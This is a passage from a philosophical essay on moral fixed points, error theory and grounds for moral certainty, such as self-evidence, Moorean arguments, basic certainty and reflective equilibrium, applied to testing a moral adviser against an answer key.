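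A vice should also show up in more than one debate. Ingram reasons that someone dogmatic about naturalism will defend it wherever it is threatened, including in debates about numbers, logic and conscious experience. J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in *Ethics* (1977), did hope to account for such things in empirical terms, but error theory doesn't require this. Another error theorist could think that conscious experience is irreducibly non-natural and still find moral properties too strange to believe in. Kyriacou could narrow the charge to fit that person, and keep narrowing it for others, until it was only that error theorists are dogmatic about error theory. It would then predict that they defend error theory when someone attacks it, which they would do even if they weren't dogmatic. Error theorists could also accuse nonnaturalists, in turn, of being blinded by nonnaturalism.

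Ingram seems right about the vice, because a persuasive argument can lead people to accept a false theory without any flaw of character. But Kyriacou says in a note that his account could do without the talk of virtue and vice. The distinction between grasping a fixed point and acknowledging it is still worth keeping, since an error theorist may react to the put-down at the party exactly as the other guests do.

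### Only the conditional

Evers and Streumer offer the rival explanation that Kyriacou asked for. Suppose a Christian believes that God rewards benevolence, and thinks that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. The belief then has framework status, since it helps determine what counts as Christianity. If framework status were a sign of conceptual truth, the Christian could conclude that the concepts guarantee that God rewards whatever is benevolent.

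That conclusion would be a mistake, because if there is no God, then God doesn't reward benevolence, and the concepts don't guarantee that there is a God. At most they guarantee that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence, which an atheist can consistently accept.

Evers and Streumer say the same about morality. It is not a conceptual truth that anything has the property of being wrong, and if nothing has it, killing another person for sport doesn't have it either. So the concepts guarantee at most that *if anything is wrong*, killing another person for sport is. If anything is morally admirable, thanking a benefactor who sacrificed a great deal is, and if anything is a moral reason, there is some moral reason to give help that requires almost no sacrifice. Error theorists can accept all of these conditionals, and on this reading they are no more confused about morality than atheists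 are about Christianity.

The conditional reading also accounts for the four marks. The conditional alone can explain why a system that permitted recreational slaughter would not count as a moral system. Error theorists could accept the marks of necessity and a priori knowability anyway. Evers and Streumer attribute the bewilderment that people feel when someone denies a fixed point to what the error theorist Jonas Olson calls the emotional difficulty of accepting error theory.

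Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could object that this argument proves too much. Nobody thinks "Unmarried men are bachelors" must be rewritten as "If anything is a bachelor, unmarried men are bachelors" to count as a conceptual truth. Evers and Streumer answer that the concept of a bachelor just is the concept of an unmarried man, so the existence of an unmarried man is enough for there to be a bachelor. Benevolence is not enough for there to be a reward from God, because that also requires God to exist. They say recreational slaughter is likewise not enough for there to be wrongness, because that also requires something to actually have the property of being wrong.

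The comparison with bachelors leaves out some cases. "Scarlet" and "red" express different concepts, yet "Scarlet things are red" doesn't need "if anything is red" in front of it, because the existence of a scarlet thing guarantees that something is red. Nothing can be red unless something has the property of redness, but any scarlet thing has that property. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, recreational slaughter guarantees in the same way that something is wrong. If the error theorist is right, it no more guarantees this than benevolence guarantees that God exists. The bachelor example can't settle which comparison is better, because both sides can accept what Evers and Streumer say about bachelors.

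### The anti-moralist

Evers and Streumer foresee that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might reply that wrongness requires nothing of the world beyond acts like the hunters' killing of a stranger for sport. They use an imaginary *anti-moralist* to argue that this reply would make the theory much less attractive to nonnaturalists.

The anti-moralist lacks the concept WRONG and has another, WRONG-anti, which plays the same part in his life that WRONG plays in ours. He tends to avoid acts he judges to be wrong-anti and to blame people who do them. But he takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop recreational slaughter, so he would condemn a bystander who wrestled the gun from one of the hunters.

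If someone tells the anti-moralist that people should guide their behaviour by WRONG, he can reply that they should-anti guide it by WRONG-anti. If someone calls him irrational, he can call that person irrational-anti, and so on for every other normative word. Nonnaturalists ordinarily think they can break this deadlock, because on their view some acts really have the property of being wrong and no act has the property of being wrong-anti. They can even accept the anti-moralist's conditional that if anything is wrong-anti, stopping a slaughter is, and then deny that anything is wrong-anti.

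Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could not give this answer if they took the way out. If the concept WRONG and the natural facts about the hunt are enough to make the hunt wrong, then the concept WRONG-anti and the natural facts about the rescue would seem to be enough to make the rescue wrong-anti. Evers and Streumer conclude that the theory would no longer look like a form of realism, since the anti-moralist could make the same claim about his own concepts.

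But the two verdicts don't contradict each other. A rescue could be both wrong-anti and admirable, just as the same position could be allowed in one board game and forbidden in another. So the anti-moralist doesn't show that the hunt isn't wrong, or even that its wrongness isn't a conceptual truth. He does challenge the further idea that wrongness has an authority that wrong-antiness lacks. A hospital that wants to know whether assisted dying is wrong doesn't have to settle that dispute. It only has to check that its adviser doesn't use "wrong" to mean wrong-anti, and one question about recreational slaughter would be enough to find out.

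### Access to concepts and the problem of qualifications

David Copp makes a different case against the theory in "Are There Substantive Moral Conceptual Truths?" (2018), a chapter in a collection on moral scepticism. According to Machuca, who edited the collection, Copp argues that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory of concepts faces much the same difficulties as the nonnatural facts it allows nonnaturalists to do without, and that the fixed points, though substantive, are not conceptual truths.

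*Moral Skepticism*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the collection, explains the first of these arguments in more detail. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treat concepts as abstract objects and say that people learn conceptual truths by grasping them. Copp asks what this grasping is, and why the beliefs it produces should match the abstract objects other than by coincidence. Sceptics have long asked the same about nonnatural moral facts. Copp considers several replies that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might give and finds problems with all of them. The reviewer, who is drawn to both error theory and scepticism about moral knowledge, calls the result "a devastating takedown".

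Copp's question about grasping may be devastating for the theory of concepts, but people could still know the fixed points. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a similar puzzle about how anyone could know anything about numbers if numbers lie outside space and time and cause nothing. People were right to go on trusting simple arithmetic while philosophers worked on the puzzle. Folke Tersman argues in the same collection, by Machuca's account, that the moral version of Benacerraf's puzzle cannot undermine moral knowledge unless sceptics add empirical considerations, such as evolution or moral disagreement. Copp's question therefore counts against one explanation of how people know that humiliating others for pleasure is wrong, but on its own it gives little reason to doubt that they know it.

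Copp gives two reasons for denying that the fixed points are conceptual truths. First, he finds it implausible that error theory is conceptually false in the way that "Some bachelors are married" is. This doubt is fair, but conceptual falsehoods can be subtle, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would gladly say that this one is. Second, he argues that the fixed points need qualifications to escape bizarre counterexamples, and that once qualified, they are clearly not conceptual truths.

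The world in which people regenerate after being killed is a counterexample to the unrestricted fixed points, and limiting them to beings like us avoids it. The limited proposition may well be true, but it is harder to believe that the concept of being wrong contains, even implicitly, a guarantee about creatures with human bodies under roughly Earth's laws of nature. The chain of essences from wrongness to human beings shows at most that such a guarantee is possible.

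This point about qualifications also applies to the conditional reading. "If anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong" may also be false in the world of regenerating people, since breaking promises might still be wrong there. The conditional would then need the same qualifications as the original claim, and if they prevent the original from being a conceptual truth, they presumably prevent the conditional from being one too. This doesn't undermine Evers and Streumer's claim, which is only that the concepts could guarantee no more than the conditionals.

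### Reasons to care

David Killoren's "Why Care About Moral Fixed Points?" (2016) argues that even if the concepts guaranteed everything that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say they do, the fixed points would give people no reason to care about morality and would therefore be normatively irrelevant. Killoren thinks this conclusion is so hard to accept that it counts against the theory.

The rules of chess guarantee that a bishop may not move straight down a file. A person who learns this has learned something about chess but has no reason yet to play it, or to follow the rules when moving a bishop around the board to amuse a child. Someone might similarly think that if the concept of wrongness guaranteed that recreational slaughter is wrong, a person could accept this and still ask what it has to do with how they should live.

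Kyriacou (2019), in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the 'Why Be Moral?' Question*, replies that if the fixed points exist, they are necessarily relevant to what rational agents should do. He thinks they can appear irrelevant because people sometimes fail as rational agents. On this view, someone who agrees that the hunt is wrong but doesn't care is failing to be rational, and their indifference doesn't reveal a gap in the theory.

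Kyriacou presents this as an answer from within the fixed-points framework, and it is more convincing there than outside it. The anti-moralist would say that he cares about what a rational-anti agent should-anti care about. Replying that rational agents care about wrongness would require some reason to prefer being rational to being rational-anti, and whether there is such a reason was already in dispute.

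In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and colleagues divide the problem into three questions: why people should follow morality over other familiar systems such as prudence, why they should follow it over schmorality, and why any one person, thinking about their own life, should be moral. Their explanation of moral reasons relies on more than concepts. It holds that some ways of treating what has moral worth, such as a person's well-being, are *befitting* and others are not. Humiliating a colleague for fun is presumably an unbefitting way to treat someone whose well-being matters, and on their account this helps explain why there is a strong reason not to do it, whatever the humiliator wants.

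Killoren's objection matters very little to a tester if the test covers only verdicts. A hospital that asks an adviser whether assisted dying is wrong has already decided to take the answer seriously. The objection would matter more if the hospital also wanted the adviser to run a ward, because someone might know which acts are wrong and not care.

### Essences in *The Moral Universe*

In *The Moral Universe* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Bengson and colleagues keep the essences of moral concepts and add the essences of actions and moral properties. On their account, the wrongness of recreational slaughter is both a conceptual truth and a fact of *real definition*, which is a fact about what something in the world is rather than how people think about it. "Water is H₂O" is a rough non-moral example.

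The change affects the force of the earlier objections. Evers and Streumer had used the example of Fred, who is slaughtering someone for recreation. If the original fixed point is a conceptual truth, it combines with the natural fact about what Fred is doing to make his action wrong, and nonnaturalists don't need any nonnatural moral facts. But we can't conclude from the conditional "If anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong" that Fred's action is wrong without the further premise that something is wrong. Evers and Streumer concluded that nonnaturalists would have to appeal to nonnatural facts again.

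In 2014 Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treated such facts as optional. In the book, they and Bengson call their view a "heavyweight" realism and criticise philosophers who try to defend moral truth without metaphysics. They can therefore tell the anti-moralist that acts really can be wrong and cannot be wrong-anti. But their theory no longer avoids the commitment that made nonnaturalism controversial.

Error theorists could accept the claim about concepts, that the concept of wrongness applies to recreational slaughter if it applies to anything. But they have to reject the claim about acts, that being wrong is part of what recreational slaughter is, because recreational slaughter does happen, and any instance of it would then be wrong. Someone undecided between error theory and realism will probably find this second claim about as believable as the wrongness of slaughter itself, so it gives them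 little independent reason to side with the realists.

Bengson and colleagues have not withdrawn the charge of conceptual deficiency. They distinguish two types of deficiency and diagnose the nihilist, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong, before making what they call "a plea for humility". Other philosophers are still discussing the book. At Harvard University's two-day workshop *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), which Killoren helped to organise, Sarah McGrath spoke on how people know the fixed points, and Matt Bedke gave a talk called "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?"

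### Testing a judge with conditionals

A tester who already accepts that some things are wrong can keep almost all of the answer key under the conditional reading. "If anything is wrong, humiliating people purely for enjoyment is wrong" and "Something is wrong" together entail that humiliating people purely for enjoyment is wrong. Adding "Something is wrong" yields all six listed anchors about wrongdoing in the same way. The anchors about gratitude and aid need the premises that something is morally admirable and that something is a moral reason, which hardly anyone who thinks some things are wrong will reject.

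The extra premise still needs a source. If the hospital's staff were asked why they are so sure that anything is wrong, they would probably mention torture or an act of cruelty they had seen, which would be one of the anchors or something very like it. They could then use the conditionals to get from that anchor to the others, but the conditionals can't support the anchor they started from, so at least one moral proposition has to be secure for a reason other than its concepts.

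The objections matter more for what a tester can conclude from a wrong answer. On Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view, a person who rejects many fixed points is no longer thinking morally, but Ingram's error theorist rejects them all after thinking about morality with some care. And if Copp is right, rejecting a fixed point may show only that a person has a false moral belief, like someone who understands the word "planet" but is wrong about how many planets there are. The answer is still wrong and a reason to hesitate before trusting the judge, but the tester can't infer that the judge doesn't understand the question.

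Two candidates for the hospital's post might both deny that it is wrong to humiliate people purely for enjoyment. One is an error theorist, and the other thinks that theft and lying are wrong. Both get the same mark on plain anchors. A tester can distinguish them by asking whether, if some acts were wrong, humiliating people for enjoyment would be among them. The error theorist can say yes, but the other candidate, who already thinks some acts are wrong, will say no.

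The question's wording matters because logicians often treat an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, an error theorist, who thinks nothing is wrong, has to accept "If anything is wrong, whistling is wrong" along with the sentence about humiliation, so the question tests nothing. Asking whether the sentences are necessarily true doesn't help, because some error theorists may think that nothing could possibly be wrong, and on that view both sentences are trivially necessary. The tester should ask the candidate to take seriously the supposition that some things are wrong, and should mix harmless acts such as whistling with the cruel ones. A candidate who sorts them correctly has shown some grasp of what wrongness would be, whether or not she thinks anything is wrong.

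She could then say whether assisted dying would be wrong if anything were wrong. The hospital might reasonably listen to her, just as a bishop might consult an atheist who knew canon law better than anyone else in the diocese.

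## Other grounds for treating a moral proposition as fixed

On the conditional reading, the hospital's staff still need at least one moral proposition that is secure for some reason other than its concepts. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons, most of them long before Cuneo and Shafer-Landau wrote. A tester who rejects the pair's theory of concepts can therefore keep much of their list, but the reason the tester adopts affects which propositions qualify and what a wrong answer means.

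### Self-evidence

A proposition is self-evident if a person can know it by understanding it and thinking about it, without inferring it from anything else. Self-evidence resembles conceptual truth, but someone can believe that some moral propositions are self-evident without believing that concepts have essences, or that those essences guarantee that slaughter is wrong.

An obvious worry is that prejudices can seem self-evident too. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, gives four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet to have the highest certainty available:

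1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with everything else the person accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it who is as likely to be right as the person who affirms it.

Sidgwick insisted on reflection because people mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for insight. He noted that people can often see at a glance what is polite and want no further reason for doing it, although the only authority on etiquette is custom. He suspected that everyone's moral code contains some rules like this, since they are easy to spot in other people's codes. A tester could ask whether a candidate proposition would still seem true if local custom were different. This would rule out a rule about who may speak first at dinner, but not the wrongness of humiliating people for pleasure. Sidgwick also warned that self-interest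 can distort judgment. Slaveholders would have found the question harder to answer honestly about slavery because they had so much to gain from one answer.

Sidgwick concluded that the maxims of common-sense morality generally fail his conditions. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but people disagree once the maxims are made precise. Almost anyone will say that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds if the person who made it was misinformed, or if keeping it would no longer do anybody any good. Adding exceptions for such cases makes the principle too complicated to seem self-evident. Sidgwick kept looking for self-evident principles that were neither common opinion nor circular, and the few he accepted are very abstract.

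Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's propositions do better than the old maxims. The one about breaking a promise merely because keeping it would be a nuisance is fairly precise, and people keep agreeing with it because it describes an easy case. The words "pro tanto" also help keep the propositions consistent with one another. Sidgwick would probably have found them too narrow, because he wanted principles from which people could work out what to do, but an answer key can consist of narrow propositions.

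The condition about disagreement causes more trouble. Sidgwick thought that if someone denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that I am, I should suspend judgment for the time being. So when a judge rejects an anchor, that is some evidence against the anchor as well as against the judge. If the hospital knows nothing about its adviser, the agreement of nearly everyone else should easily outweigh the adviser's denial. If it already thinks the adviser is as reliable as its own staff, it should reexamine the anchor. Careful philosophers who accept error theory deny every anchor. To set their denial aside, a tester has to find a fault in their arguments.

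People also object that self-evident propositions shouldn't need defending, yet philosophers defend them at length. Sidgwick, in *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), replied with Aristotle's distinction between what comes first logically and what comes first in a particular person's mind. A proposition may depend on no other proposition, but someone may still need an argument to reach it from what they already believe.

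W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, similarly thought that self-evident moral principles become evident, as mathematical axioms do, only to people who are mature enough and have given them enough attention. The contemporary philosopher Robert Audi calls a truth self-evident if anyone who adequately understands it is thereby justified in believing it, and knows it if they believe it on the basis of that understanding. A person can understand such a truth and still not believe it. For example, many people have to think for a moment before they see that if there had never been any siblings, there would never have been any first cousins.

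These accounts make it easier to explain how an intelligent judge could deny an anchor. The judge might not have thought about it long enough, or might be too attached to a theory. But if self-evident propositions don't have to be obvious, a tester can't recognise them by how obvious they feel, and has to rely on something like Sidgwick's conditions.

### Moorean certainty

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore responded to doubts about the external world by holding up his hands. He claimed to be more certain that he was looking at a pencil than of any of the four assumptions in a sceptical argument he attributed to Bertrand Russell. So he rejected the argument without saying which assumption was false. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, sets out a moral version:

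1. If moral error theory is true, torturing innocent children just for fun is not wrong.
2. Torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong.
3. Therefore, moral error theory is false.

This seems to beg the question, because nobody who accepted error theory would grant the second step. Sampson replies in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* that the point of a Moorean argument is to compare the plausibility of its premises with that of the opposing premises. Zeno argued that nothing moves, because moving would require completing infinitely many tasks. Most people can't say where he went wrong, but they are right to keep believing that cars move, since that is far more credible than his premises. Sampson makes the same comparison with Jonas Olson's argument that moral facts would require categorical reasons and that such reasons are too strange to exist. Olson says he can't argue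 for the strangeness, which he regards as "metaphysical bedrock". Sampson asks whether Olson's premises are together more plausible than the claim that it is wrong to stab someone for interrupting you.

On this account, a proposition is fixed because it is more credible than the case against it, so it can stop being fixed if a better case comes along. McPherson imagines someone who hears from physicists that a brick is mostly empty space and raps on it to prove them wrong. In the seventeenth century, it might have been reasonable to treat the solidity of a stone slab as beyond question, but it no longer is.

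McPherson thinks the moral argument is much weaker than the one about hands. Confidence alone can't support either of them, because people can be irrationally confident, as a devoted astrologer is. But it can be indirect evidence. If two friends split a restaurant bill and get different totals, they may reasonably accept the total of whichever friend is better at sums, without checking the working. McPherson looks for other indirect evidence of this sort and settles on five questions:

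- How confident are people in the ordinary claim, compared with the claim that conflicts with it?
- Do people without philosophical training accept the conflicting claim?
- How many of their other beliefs, and how many different sorts of belief, would people have to change?
- Which side fits better with methods that people already trust, such as perception and science?
- Is there a credible *debunking explanation* of the ordinary claim, meaning one that explains why it seems true in a way that gives people reason to stop trusting the appearance?

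The claim about hands wins easily on the first four and roughly ties on the last. The claim about torture wins on confidence. But plenty of people who have never studied philosophy think that nothing is really right or wrong, as McPherson says every ethics professor knows. Giving up belief in morality would also leave physics, perception and most ordinary beliefs intact, whereas giving up belief in the external world would leave almost nothing.

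McPherson considers debunking explanations the most serious problem. Disgust can influence moral judgments, and people adjust their values to suit their jobs. Gilbert Harman suggested that people condemn harming more strongly than refusing to help because rich and poor both gain from a ban on harm, while a strong duty to help would cost the rich a lot. Harman's suggestion, if true, should worry someone who is sure they owe strangers little. It casts much less doubt on the wrongness of torture for fun, which people condemn whatever their income. A debunking explanation threatens the anchors only if it can explain the judgments that nearly everyone shares.

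Olson argues that natural selection favoured keeping agreements, returning favours and looking after relatives, and that moral talk helped to enforce these habits. Most people also find it distressing to watch others suffer, and he thinks this distress causes them to believe that harming is wrong. If that is why the claim about torture seems so plausible, its plausibility may not be evidence that it is true.

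Sampson replies that Olson's explanation depends on whether moral realists may assume at least one moral truth, such as that pain is bad, which philosophers dispute. If they may, they can explain how evolution might have produced largely true moral beliefs. Sampson thinks such a controversial explanation can't cancel the enormous advantage that the claim about torture starts with. *Metaethical Mooreanism*, a dissertation from Purdue University, similarly argues that the debunker needs many controversial commitments, which are together less credible than the moral claim. Sampson also offers a premise that evolution seems less likely to have distorted, namely that a vivid memory of having toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that one had toast. This may be a problem for error theorists like Olson, who reject irreducible reasons for belief along with moral ones. It doesn't help a tester,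 because someone could accept the reason about toast and still deny that anything is morally wrong.

Scarfone (2021), in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, objects to how Mooreans reply once the error theorist has given an argument. A defendant is presumed innocent, but once the prosecution has produced compelling evidence, the defence can't just repeat the presumption. Scarfone thinks Mooreans do something like this when they reassert that some things are wrong. The comparison is good, though a defence lawyer can also win by pointing out that the prosecution's evidence is weak, which is roughly what Sampson tries to do.

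McPherson raises another doubt in a footnote, where he says he is sometimes tempted to think he is certain only that torturing children is wrong *rather than all right*, or that it is wrong *if anything is*. An error theorist can accept the second claim, and may avoid denying the first by also rejecting claims of moral permission. If that is all he is certain of, his certainty gives the hospital's staff only the conditionals they already had, not the extra premise they lacked. Someone who had just walked in on the torture of a child would probably not report such a guarded conviction, though Olson could attribute that to distress.

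McPherson thinks the usual arguments for error theory have attractive replies, and he doesn't conclude that the theory is true. So a tester can still defend the anchors by finding faults in those arguments.

Moorean certainty can also admit propositions that should not be treated as fixed. In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson considers a meat-eater who is more certain that eating meat is permissible than of any premise in the arguments for vegetarianism. This reasoning looks much like Moore's, but McPherson warns against assuming that all Moorean arguments are equally good. A tester who relied on personal confidence alone could put one side of an unresolved dispute into the answer key, as the slaveholding tester did.

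### Basic moral certainty

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that Moore was right to dismiss doubts about his hands but wrong to say that he *knew* he had them. In the notes that became *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein reserves "know" for beliefs that people can justify, challenge and doubt. In ordinary circumstances, people can't do any of these things with the belief that they have hands. It "stands fast", and their other judgments turn on it as a door turns on its hinges.

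Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, argues that morality has certainties of this sort. His main example is that it is very wrong to kill an innocent and non-threatening person without some special justification or excuse. He thinks this certainty comes from people's nature as vulnerable social creatures who need to live together, and that the idea of moral wrongness depends on this certainty. One can recognise a basic certainty by trying to assert, question or justify it in ordinary conversation. For example, someone who suddenly remarked over lunch that it is wrong to kill people would alarm everyone at the table.

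Justifications sound odd too. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Franklin Miller proposed that killing is wrong because it leaves the victim universally and irreversibly disabled. Pleasants agrees that killing does this, but audiences tend to laugh when he reads them such explanations, and he takes this as a sign that the explanation has disturbed something basic. The laughter seems weak evidence that people don't *know* killing is wrong. It would also be odd to announce over lunch that seven is greater than three, because everyone at the table surely knows it and doesn't need to be told.

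Pleasants's critics accept that there are basic certainties about the physical world but doubt that there are moral ones. Steffan Rummens points out that a murderer can break a moral norm he accepts, whereas someone who believes that people have no wings can't jump out of the window and fly off. Pleasants replies that a person can jump out of the window flapping his arms, and will suffer for it, much as the murderer suffers guilt and punishment. The murderer may be certain that he did wrong. This reply works because moral certainty concerns what people should do, and people often do what they think they shouldn't.

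Robert Brice raises a harder objection, that societies have disagreed about who counts as innocent and even about who counts as a person. On his view, the wrongness of killing is moral knowledge that people "arrive at" by learning it in a particular society, not a universal certainty they begin with. Rummens adds that many societies have denied some or even most of the moral certainties that people now take for granted. Pleasants answers that every society has been certain that killing as such is wrong but has allowed exceptions, which often differ greatly between societies. He includes Nazi Germany, where he says citizens learned to treat whole groups of people as dangerous non-persons but remained certain that it was wrong to kill anyone they still recognised as a person. As evidence that this certainty survives, he mentions that Himmler and Eichmann reacted with visceral horror to mass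 killings they believed to be justified.

If Pleasants is right about this, the certainty is universal, but a tester can learn very little from it. A judge could have it and still approve of genocide if his list of exceptions were long enough. The hospital's question is about a possible exception. Pleasants observes that probably no pacifist condemns every type of killing, including voluntary euthanasia, and someone can intelligibly doubt whether it is wrong to kill a patient who asks to die.

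Such a certainty is also difficult to use as a test item, because an answer key consists of propositions. Fairhurst (2023), in *Some concerns about the idea of basic moral certainty*, describes basic moral certainties as nonpropositional and shown unreflectively in how people act. But Pleasants allows that philosophers can put them into words to illustrate them, so the tester could write "killing innocent people is wrong" in the answer key and mark judges against it. The tester doesn't have to know this in Wittgenstein's special sense, as long as the sentence is true and the tester has no real doubt about it. Otherwise nobody could use "people have heads" to check whether a patient was confused after an operation.

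But agreeing with the sentence doesn't show that a judge has this certainty. Suppose a hospital is short of beds, and a member of its planning committee lists killing some of the patients as an option, then recommends against it because it would be wrong. The verdict is correct, but the other members would still be horrified that the option was listed. A test for basic certainty has to detect what a judge never considers, and a questionnaire does this poorly.

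### Provisional fixed points

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gives as examples of provisional fixed points the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He thinks people can be confident of these judgments because they have examined the questions carefully and reached what they take to be an impartial view, one that their own interests are unlikely to have distorted. People are much less sure how to distribute wealth and authority, and a theory that fits the fixed points may help them decide.

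This is close to what the hospital wants to do with its adviser, though Rawls is testing theories. A theory has the advantage of written principles, so anyone can follow how they lead from a verdict on racial discrimination to one on the distribution of wealth. A judge may be unable or unwilling to explain how he gets from one verdict to the next.

The fixed points remain open to revision because Rawls uses the method of reflective equilibrium. As McPherson describes it, people begin with their *considered judgments*, which they hold steadily when strong emotion and self-interest are not affecting them. They are very unlikely to give up a fixed point in this process.

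The main objection is that people can make their prejudices coherent. A slaveholder might find principles that fitted all his judgments about slaves. Rawls therefore preferred a *wide* reflective equilibrium, which people reach only after considering every plausible conception of morality and the reasonable arguments for each. Norman Daniels, who defended the wide version, thought that a narrow equilibrium, which only fits principles to judgments, offers little reassurance if the original judgments came from bias, historical accident or ideology.

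Even the wide version may not be enough. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that many people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of reds a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black. Some might still accept it after hearing every good argument against it. One could reply that the method should go by how people *ought* to respond to the arguments. McPherson thinks this makes the method more plausible but reduces it to little more than advice to believe what the evidence supports.

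A tester can accept that, since there is evidence to cite. People used to defend racial discrimination with false factual claims about the abilities of different races. The tester can explain this to a judge who gets the item wrong, but no one can easily give a similar explanation of why recreational slaughter is wrong.

Rawls's examples also distinguish between judges better than Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's do. Many sincere and thoughtful people have believed that the state should suppress false religions, sometimes to save souls, whereas hardly anyone has defended humiliating people purely for fun. For the same reason, a wrong answer on religious intolerance doesn't show that a judge is incompetent with moral concepts. The judge may have inherited a mistaken premise about salvation, and the tester would need to hear the reasoning before deciding how much the mistake matters.

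### Almost all of the fixed points

Swinburne agrees with Cuneo and Shafer-Landau that a belief's content helps to make it moral. Someone might think it overwhelmingly important for everybody to stand on their heads three times a day, and apply this view to all people alike, but few would call it a moral belief. Swinburne also thinks that conceptual truths are propositions whose denial entails a contradiction. He finds no contradiction in denying a fixed point if "morally wrong" means only that there are important and universalisable reasons against an act. The denial is contradictory only if the fixed points are part of what "moral" means.

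But Swinburne doesn't want to write an exact list into the definition. People hold fixed points with different degrees of conviction, and somebody would dispute any list. More seriously, if "morally good" just meant belonging to a certain list of acts, anyone who proposed a change to the list would be using the words in a new sense. Nobody could then disagree about basic moral principles or discover that an old one was mistaken. So he asks for only *almost all* of the fixed points, and relies on the large overlap between different people's systems to keep them talking about the same subject.

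Systems can overlap even where their verdicts differ. In Swinburne's example, two people disagree about helping a depressed person to commit suicide. One stresses the value of life and the chance of recovery, while the other stresses that the person firmly wants to die and that this hurts nobody else. Each may admit that the other's considerations have some weight, and disagree only about which weigh more.

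Swinburne expects reflective equilibrium to reduce such disagreements, and he gives an example of how it can change a belief. John approves of killing in self-defence, in war, as punishment for murder, and in a duel over an insult. Mary agrees except about duels. She suggests a simpler principle, that killing is wrong except to prevent a killing or as a court's punishment for one. The principle explains most of what John already believes but not his view of duels, so he has a reason to give that view up. If he were very strongly convinced about duels, Swinburne says, he would be right to keep his view and reject the principle. People believe almost all the fixed points with nearly total conviction, so they will seldom give one up for a simpler principle.

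Swinburne argues that this procedure uncovers truths about the concept of morality, and doesn't just tidy people's opinions, because philosophers analyse other concepts in the same way. They once suggested that remembering an action requires a lively mental image of it, then noticed that people remember things without such images. Later they saw that someone who learns what he did from his own diary doesn't thereby remember doing it. Each case led to a better account of memory.

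The comparison gives less support to the truth of the fixed points, since they could belong to every moral system and still be false, like the central claims of astrology. To support their truth, Swinburne uses what he calls the principle of credulity, that things are probably as they seem unless there is evidence against it. Olson would offer his evolutionary explanation as such evidence, so the cluster view needs much the same defence as the Moorean argument.

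Swinburne is optimistic that all human communities would eventually agree if they reflected for long enough and learned enough about one another. If they didn't, he says, "moral" would have two or more senses. A hospital and its adviser might then each be right in their own sense, and the adviser's verdict would be of little use to the hospital. If they agree on most of the fixed points, it is less likely that they mean different things by "moral". A single wrong answer hardly matters on this view, so a tester would have to look at the whole pattern of answers.

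The table compares these five grounds with the conceptual account.

| Ground | Source of certainty | Can people revise it? | What one wrong answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual truth | The essences of moral concepts | The truth itself could not have been otherwise, but a tester may have listed a false proposition | Some conceptual deficiency, perhaps only a missed implication |
| Self-evidence | Adequate understanding and careful reflection | Yes, if the proposition proves vague, conflicts with others, or meets with denial from equally reliable people | Too little reflection, or possibly a fault in the item |
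| Moorean certainty | Greater credibility than the premises of any argument against it | Yes, if a strong enough argument appears | Too much trust in a weak argument, or the lack of a very common conviction |
| Basic moral certainty | Human nature and shared ways of acting | Not by argument, although the accepted exceptions change | Probably a misunderstanding; if sincere, a profound abnormality |
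| Provisional fixity | Careful and impartial judgment, and fit with other judgments and principles | Yes, though only for strong reasons | A probable mistake, whose importance depends on the judge's reasons |
| Cluster view | Near-total conviction, and a place in widely overlapping moral systems | Yes for a few items, but not for most of them at once | Very little without other wrong answers |

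## Whether the answers can be known independently of the judgment being tested

A tester has to know that a moral proposition is true before marking anyone's answers against it, whatever makes the proposition fixed. Unlike the temperature of ice water, the wrongness of humiliating others for pleasure seems to be discoverable only through moral judgment, which is what the tester wants to check.

### Cummins's dilemma

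Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes reflective equilibrium as ordinary scientific method under a new name. Scientists build a theory to fit their observations, dismiss some stray readings as noise, and use the theory to predict what they haven't yet observed. The prediction is convincing only if they are sure of the observations and that the theory has found the right pattern in them. Similarly, a hospital that uses an adviser's score on the anchors to decide whether to trust the adviser's verdict on assisted dying has to be sure of the anchors before it considers the pattern.

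Scientists can be sure of their observations because they can calibrate the instruments that produce them. According to Irikefe, Cummins thinks philosophers can't do this with their intuitions. He demands that intuitions be checked against answers that don't depend on intuition. Philosophers who lack such answers can't tell a sound intuition from the product of a bad theory they have absorbed without noticing, and Cummins suspects that most philosophical intuitions come from such theories. But if philosophers had the answers, they would already have a complete theory. He concludes that intuition is useless, because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

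A defender of fixed points should grant that people have access to some moral truths, but deny that this makes further judgment unnecessary. Cummins's conclusion follows only if people have access to all moral truths. A cook knows the temperatures of ice water and boiling water in advance and still needs a thermometer for the roast. Similarly, a tester could know all ten of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's propositions and still have no idea what to think about assisted dying.

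In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and four co-authors defend the possibility of partial access. They think Cummins overlooked what they call "extrapolative calibration", the kind the hospital intends. But they find no good way to do this for philosophical intuitions at present, and say only that one may be found in future. Irikefe thinks philosophers can already do it.

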